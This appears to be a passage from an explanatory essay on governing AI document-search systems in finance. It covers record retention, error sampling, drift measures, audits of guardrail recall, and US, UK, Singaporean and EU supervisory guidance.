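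European privacy law limits how long a firm may keep personal data, but a person's right to have data erased does not apply where another law requires the firm to keep it. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the same issues in US bank supervision. A bank may have to consider the data that a system creates, such as prompts, outputs, vectors and logs, as well as its source documents. It may need to revisit its privacy choices when the model, vendor, data or purpose changes.

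Several measures reduce the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting people:

- The record can refer to an exact document version instead of copying its text, as long as the firm keeps that version for as long as the record.
- A code can replace the user's or patient's name, with the key in a separate system.
- Each record can take the strictest confidentiality label of anything in it. Otherwise a manager reading the log could learn that a secret amendment exists.
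- The firm can delete personal details earlier than the rest, unless a complaint or investigation is open.

The first measure can fail without anyone noticing. If a lawyer deletes the original agreement after the loan ends, the record for March 3 will point to a file that no longer exists. Deletion software should therefore check whether any record still depends on a file before deleting it.

### Monitoring a system in use

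A firm can use the same records to track the system's performance from week to week. Some errors produce no signal because the answer passes every automatic check and the user believes it, so experts need to review a sample of answers.

Suppose lawyers check 100 answers a week and the system normally gets 2% of them wrong. They will usually find about two errors, but will sometimes find four or five by chance. If the firm investigates whenever there are at least four, it will have a false alarm about every seven weeks. If it waits for six, it will have one about every 65 weeks, and a rise in the error rate to 8% would still have an 82% chance of triggering the alarm in the first week. Six errors is the better trigger for stopping the system, while four might justify reading more answers.

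A weekly sample will usually miss rare failures, even serious ones. Morrison Foerster says bank examiners may expect monitoring to cover both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm.

The questions can also change. A system that analysts tested with questions about dividends may later receive questions about bankruptcy. Banks often measure such a shift with the population stability index, which compares each category's share in testing, eᵢ, with its share now, aᵢ:

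PSI = Σᵢ (aᵢ − eᵢ) ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

If payment questions fall from 70% to 45%, definitions stay at 20%, and everything else rises from 10% to 35%, the index is about 0.42. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.25 is a large shift. A high value is a reason to test the new questions, but it doesn't show that answers have become worse, because the new questions may be easy.

Documents also change. For example, lenders may adopt a new template that calls restricted payments "distributions", or a new office may add contracts in another language. Useful measures include the share of amendments with no linked clause, the number of documents past their review date, and how often the retriever returns nothing relevant.

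Override rates are harder to interpret. If reviewers used to release 30% of the answers that a guardrail blocked and now release 60%, either the guardrail is raising more false alarms or the firm has changed its policy without updating the classifier. A fall in the share of drafts that reviewers correct is also hard to interpret, so the firm should compare it with how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

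The firm should agree on its triggers before release, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. The loan system could use these:

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| One restricted passage reaches the model | Stop the whole system |
| Six or more wrong answers in the weekly sample | Switch to search-only mode until someone finds the cause |
| An amendment with no linked clause | Search-only mode for that borrower |
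| Reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors | Add a second reviewer for important answers |
| Stability index above 0.25 | Test the new kinds of question within a week |
| The software can't write a record | Don't send the answer |

The last row may seem strict, but an answer with no record can't be corrected later, because the firm won't know who received it.

### What an independent audit adds

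The team that runs the system chooses what to monitor, so the monitoring misses problems the team doesn't think to look for. An auditor who doesn't report to that team can check whether the controls exist, whether people use them and whether the reported figures are right.

Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits*, a December 2026 article for internal auditors, proposes five tests for each use of AI. The auditor identifies the decision the system influences, the laws and guidance that apply, and the person accountable. The auditor then looks for an inventory entry, performance monitoring with written thresholds, a vendor file and a record of who approved the use. Finally, the auditor looks for evidence that these controls operate, such as override logs. A threshold that has never been breached or reviewed is worth questioning. An approval that predates a vendor's update is weak evidence that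 anyone oversees the current version.

An auditor should trace some cases from the log record to the client letter, to check that the record is accurate, and others from the letter back to the log, to check that the log is complete. An auditor who samples only from the log would never find an answer that the software failed to log. Comparing the log with the vendor's invoices is a quick way to check for missing records. If the vendor billed for 12,000 model calls and the log contains 11,400, someone has to account for the other 600.

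The auditor can also estimate a guardrail's recall, which the firm can't calculate from flagged cases alone. The method is to take a random sample of unflagged questions, have experts label them, and scale up the violations they find. If reviewers have confirmed V violations among the flagged questions, U questions weren't flagged, and experts find m violations in a sample of n of those, then:

estimated recall = V / (V + U × m/n)

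In the earlier example of 10,000 questions, Llama Guard 3 flagged 42, of which 22 were real violations. Suppose experts label 1,000 of the other 9,958 and find eight violations. That implies about 80 missed violations and a recall of 22 out of 102, or about 22%. Because the experts found only eight violations, the 95% confidence interval for recall is wide, from about 12% to 39%. The auditor can conclude that the guardrail misses most violations but can't estimate its recall precisely.

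With a smaller sample, the firm could badly overestimate recall. If experts label only 100 questions and find no violations, up to 3% of unflagged questions, or about 300, could still be violations. At 3%, recall would be about 7%, though the firm might report that the guardrail misses nothing.

Experts' time goes further if another guardrail model first sorts the unflagged questions by how suspicious they look. Suppose it finds 958 suspicious ones, which contain 60 of the 78 missed violations, and the other 9,000 contain 18. The auditor samples 500 from each group, and the experts find about 31 violations in the first and one in the second:

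958 × 31/500 + 9,000 × 1/500 ≈ 59 + 18 = 77

The typical sampling error falls from about 26 missed violations to about 19, with the same number of labels. The auditor must scale up each group separately, because treating the 32 violations as the result of one random sample of 1,000 would give an estimate of 319, about four times too high.

The experts should receive flagged and unflagged questions mixed together, without the guardrail's verdicts. If a firm keeps flagged questions but deletes the others after a week, an auditor will lack the evidence needed for the estimate.

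### The revised US guidance on model risk

From April 2011, US banks managed the risk of wrong or misused models under guidance known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

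The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) announces new guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance isn't enforceable, and the OCC won't criticize a bank just for not following it. The agencies also plan to request information about banks' use of AI.

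The exclusion could apply to some parts of a RAG system and not others. The base model is clearly outside the guidance. Fixed rules are outside it too, because the definition excludes deterministic software with no statistical theory behind it. But the guidance may cover a small classifier that estimates the probability of a violation and generates no text. A bank that classifies the parts separately should still test them together.

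FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* reports that the agencies said existing governance practices should inform the controls for the parts excluded from the guidance. Other laws still apply. Regulatory Council gives the example of an AI assistant that helps analysts sort credit applications. Under Regulation B, a US rule against credit discrimination, the bank must give a rejected applicant the specific principal reasons for the decision, however complex the model. If the assistant summarized the file and left out a recent pay raise, the bank would need the audit record to check whether the reason it gave was the real one.

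Bank examiners began asking about AI before a new framework was in place. Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report based on three unnamed people, says AI comes up in every routine examination by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Examiners asked about its use in lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, mostly to gather facts, and didn't mandate particular practices.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

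On November 4, 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. Following a recent executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies that federal law already defines as AI, along with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The term would therefore cover an ordinary document search assistant, although researchers usually use it for a system far more capable than people.

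The framework has sixteen components grouped into six pillars. Human oversight and cybersecurity each appear in two pillars. The last column gives suggestions for what a bank with a system like the loan-agreement one could show an examiner.

| Pillar | Components | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | A statement that the system explains contracts and doesn't recommend trades |
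| Risk | Risk classification | The reasons for treating memo answers as higher-risk than definitions |
| Control | Human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Permission tests, document versions and reviewers' decisions |
| Oversight | Governance, human oversight, performance monitoring, reporting | Named owners, weekly samples and incident reports |
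| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | A test of search-only mode |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | The test report, a reconstructed answer and the auditor's recall estimate |

Testing, auditability and internal audit belong to the assurance pillar, which is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. An examiner might therefore ask about more than whether the system passed a test in January. Morrison Foerster explains that the range, rigor, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. Before release and after a material change, a bank may document what the system should and shouldn't do, which data it can reach and when a person must step in. An auditor can then compare the records with those limits.

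The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. The OCC bases risk on the potential consequences, how much authority the bank has given the system and the degree of human oversight, not on how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. According to Morrison Foerster, other factors include whether an action is reversible, how sensitive the data is and how widely the system's permissions extend. The loan system would therefore move to a higher tier if the bank let it release funds after checking a contract, even if nothing else changed.

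The OCC's framework for bank examiners doesn't set requirements for banks. The OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess their own AI, but still expects them to operate safely, soundly and within the law (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Examiners shouldn't treat AI as a separate category of risk, and they should adapt their work to the bank's size and complexity. Many banks will probably prepare for the framework's questions anyway, because it is the best public indication of what examiners may ask.

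The framework also doesn't apply to every financial firm. If the investment firm in the loan example is an adviser rather than a bank, the SEC regulates it, and the firm's recordkeeping duties matter much more than the OCC's pillars.

### State, British, Singaporean and European supervision

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group published a playbook in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. Like the OCC's framework, it is for examiners and sorts AI uses by risk. A small state bank could use the playbook's list of documents to prepare for an examination, but the list isn't a new law.

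*AI in financial services* (2026), published in October by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), presents firms with examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The examples come from the FCA's supervisory work, contact with the industry and testing programs for firms. They can show a firm where others have gone wrong, but they may not fit its own system. The binding duties are in broader rules, including the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

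The Monetary Authority of Singapore issues guidelines as well as binding notices. Breaching a guideline isn't an offense, but the authority can consider it when judging how risky a firm is. This gives the guidelines more force than the OCC's framework formally has. In November 2025, the authority proposed AI risk guidelines that would cover generative AI and agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its impact, complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The Singapore banks' own handbook is industry guidance.

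The European Union relies more on binding law. Its AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. These systems must record events automatically, and the firms using them must keep the logs for at least six months. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, so a firm has to check which date applies to its system. A tool that reads corporate loan agreements probably isn't high-risk under the act.

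Older European laws may matter more for that tool. Under MiFID II, investment firms must generally keep required records for five years, much longer than the AI Act's minimum. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to report major technology incidents and keep a register of their technology suppliers, which would include the vendor of a rented model.

| Place | Binding law | Guidance and material for examiners |
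|---|---|---|
| United States | Securities recordkeeping rules, Regulation B, rules on protecting customer data | SR 26-2, the OCC's framework, the state playbook |
| United Kingdom | Consumer Duty, senior managers regime | FCA examples of good practice and areas for improvement |
| Singapore | Laws and the authority's notices | Proposed AI risk guidelines, the banks' handbook |
| European Union | AI Act, MiFID II, Digital Operational Resilience Act, privacy law | ESMA's briefing on investment advice |

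Regulatory Council notes that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 interpretive rules, policy statements and advisory opinions in May 2025, while Regulation B stayed the same. A bank that had recorded only "complies with agency guidance" as its reason for a control would have lost that reason, even though the law might still require the control. A better audit entry names the law, explains how the bank interprets it and lists any guidance separately.

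### Flexible supervision or firmer rules

The main argument for flexibility is that detailed rules would quickly be out of date. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) reports that US regulators have signaled that AI is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but adds that banks still have to deal with the risks. The OCC plans to update its framework regularly for the same reason. A rule written in 2024 for systems that search once and answer might not cover an agent that runs dozens of searches.

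Uniform rules can also impose work that protects nobody. Regulatory Council argues that putting a drafting assistant through validation designed for quantitative models "produces paperwork, not assurance". A fixed performance standard would also be difficult to write. Llama Guard 3's recall on financial questions differed so much between tests that a rule requiring 50% recall would mean little unless regulators also specified the test.

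Supporters of the current approach can point to Harker (2026), who argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have tools for making sure these systems operate safely. An examiner can ask for a test report or a vendor contract today under any of the frameworks above.

One argument for firmer rules is that some systems have no owner. When a bank marks a tool as outside model risk management, the operational risk team may assume that someone else is responsible for it. Regulatory Council calls such a tool an orphan and considers it the real audit risk. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. A bank has little reason to prepare a list of those people if it can ignore the guidance without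 criticism.

Voluntary standards also make firms hard to compare. If one bank keeps every passage and score for five years and another keeps only the final answers, an examiner would know far more about the first bank's mistakes. The first bank, though more careful, could look worse because it has better evidence of its errors. Without a common minimum, firms may not learn which records they needed until a regulator brings a case.

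The two sides disagree less about records than about performance standards. A rule could require a firm to be able to reconstruct any important answer, without prescribing the model, the guardrail or an acceptable error rate. An examiner might choose 20 answers from client letters and investment memos and give the firm two days to show how the system produced each one. The same rule would work for a single search or a long agentic run, and a small bank that uses AI only to draft routine emails would have very little to reconstruct. Regulators would still have to decide which answers count as important and how long firms must keep the personal data needed to reconstruct them.
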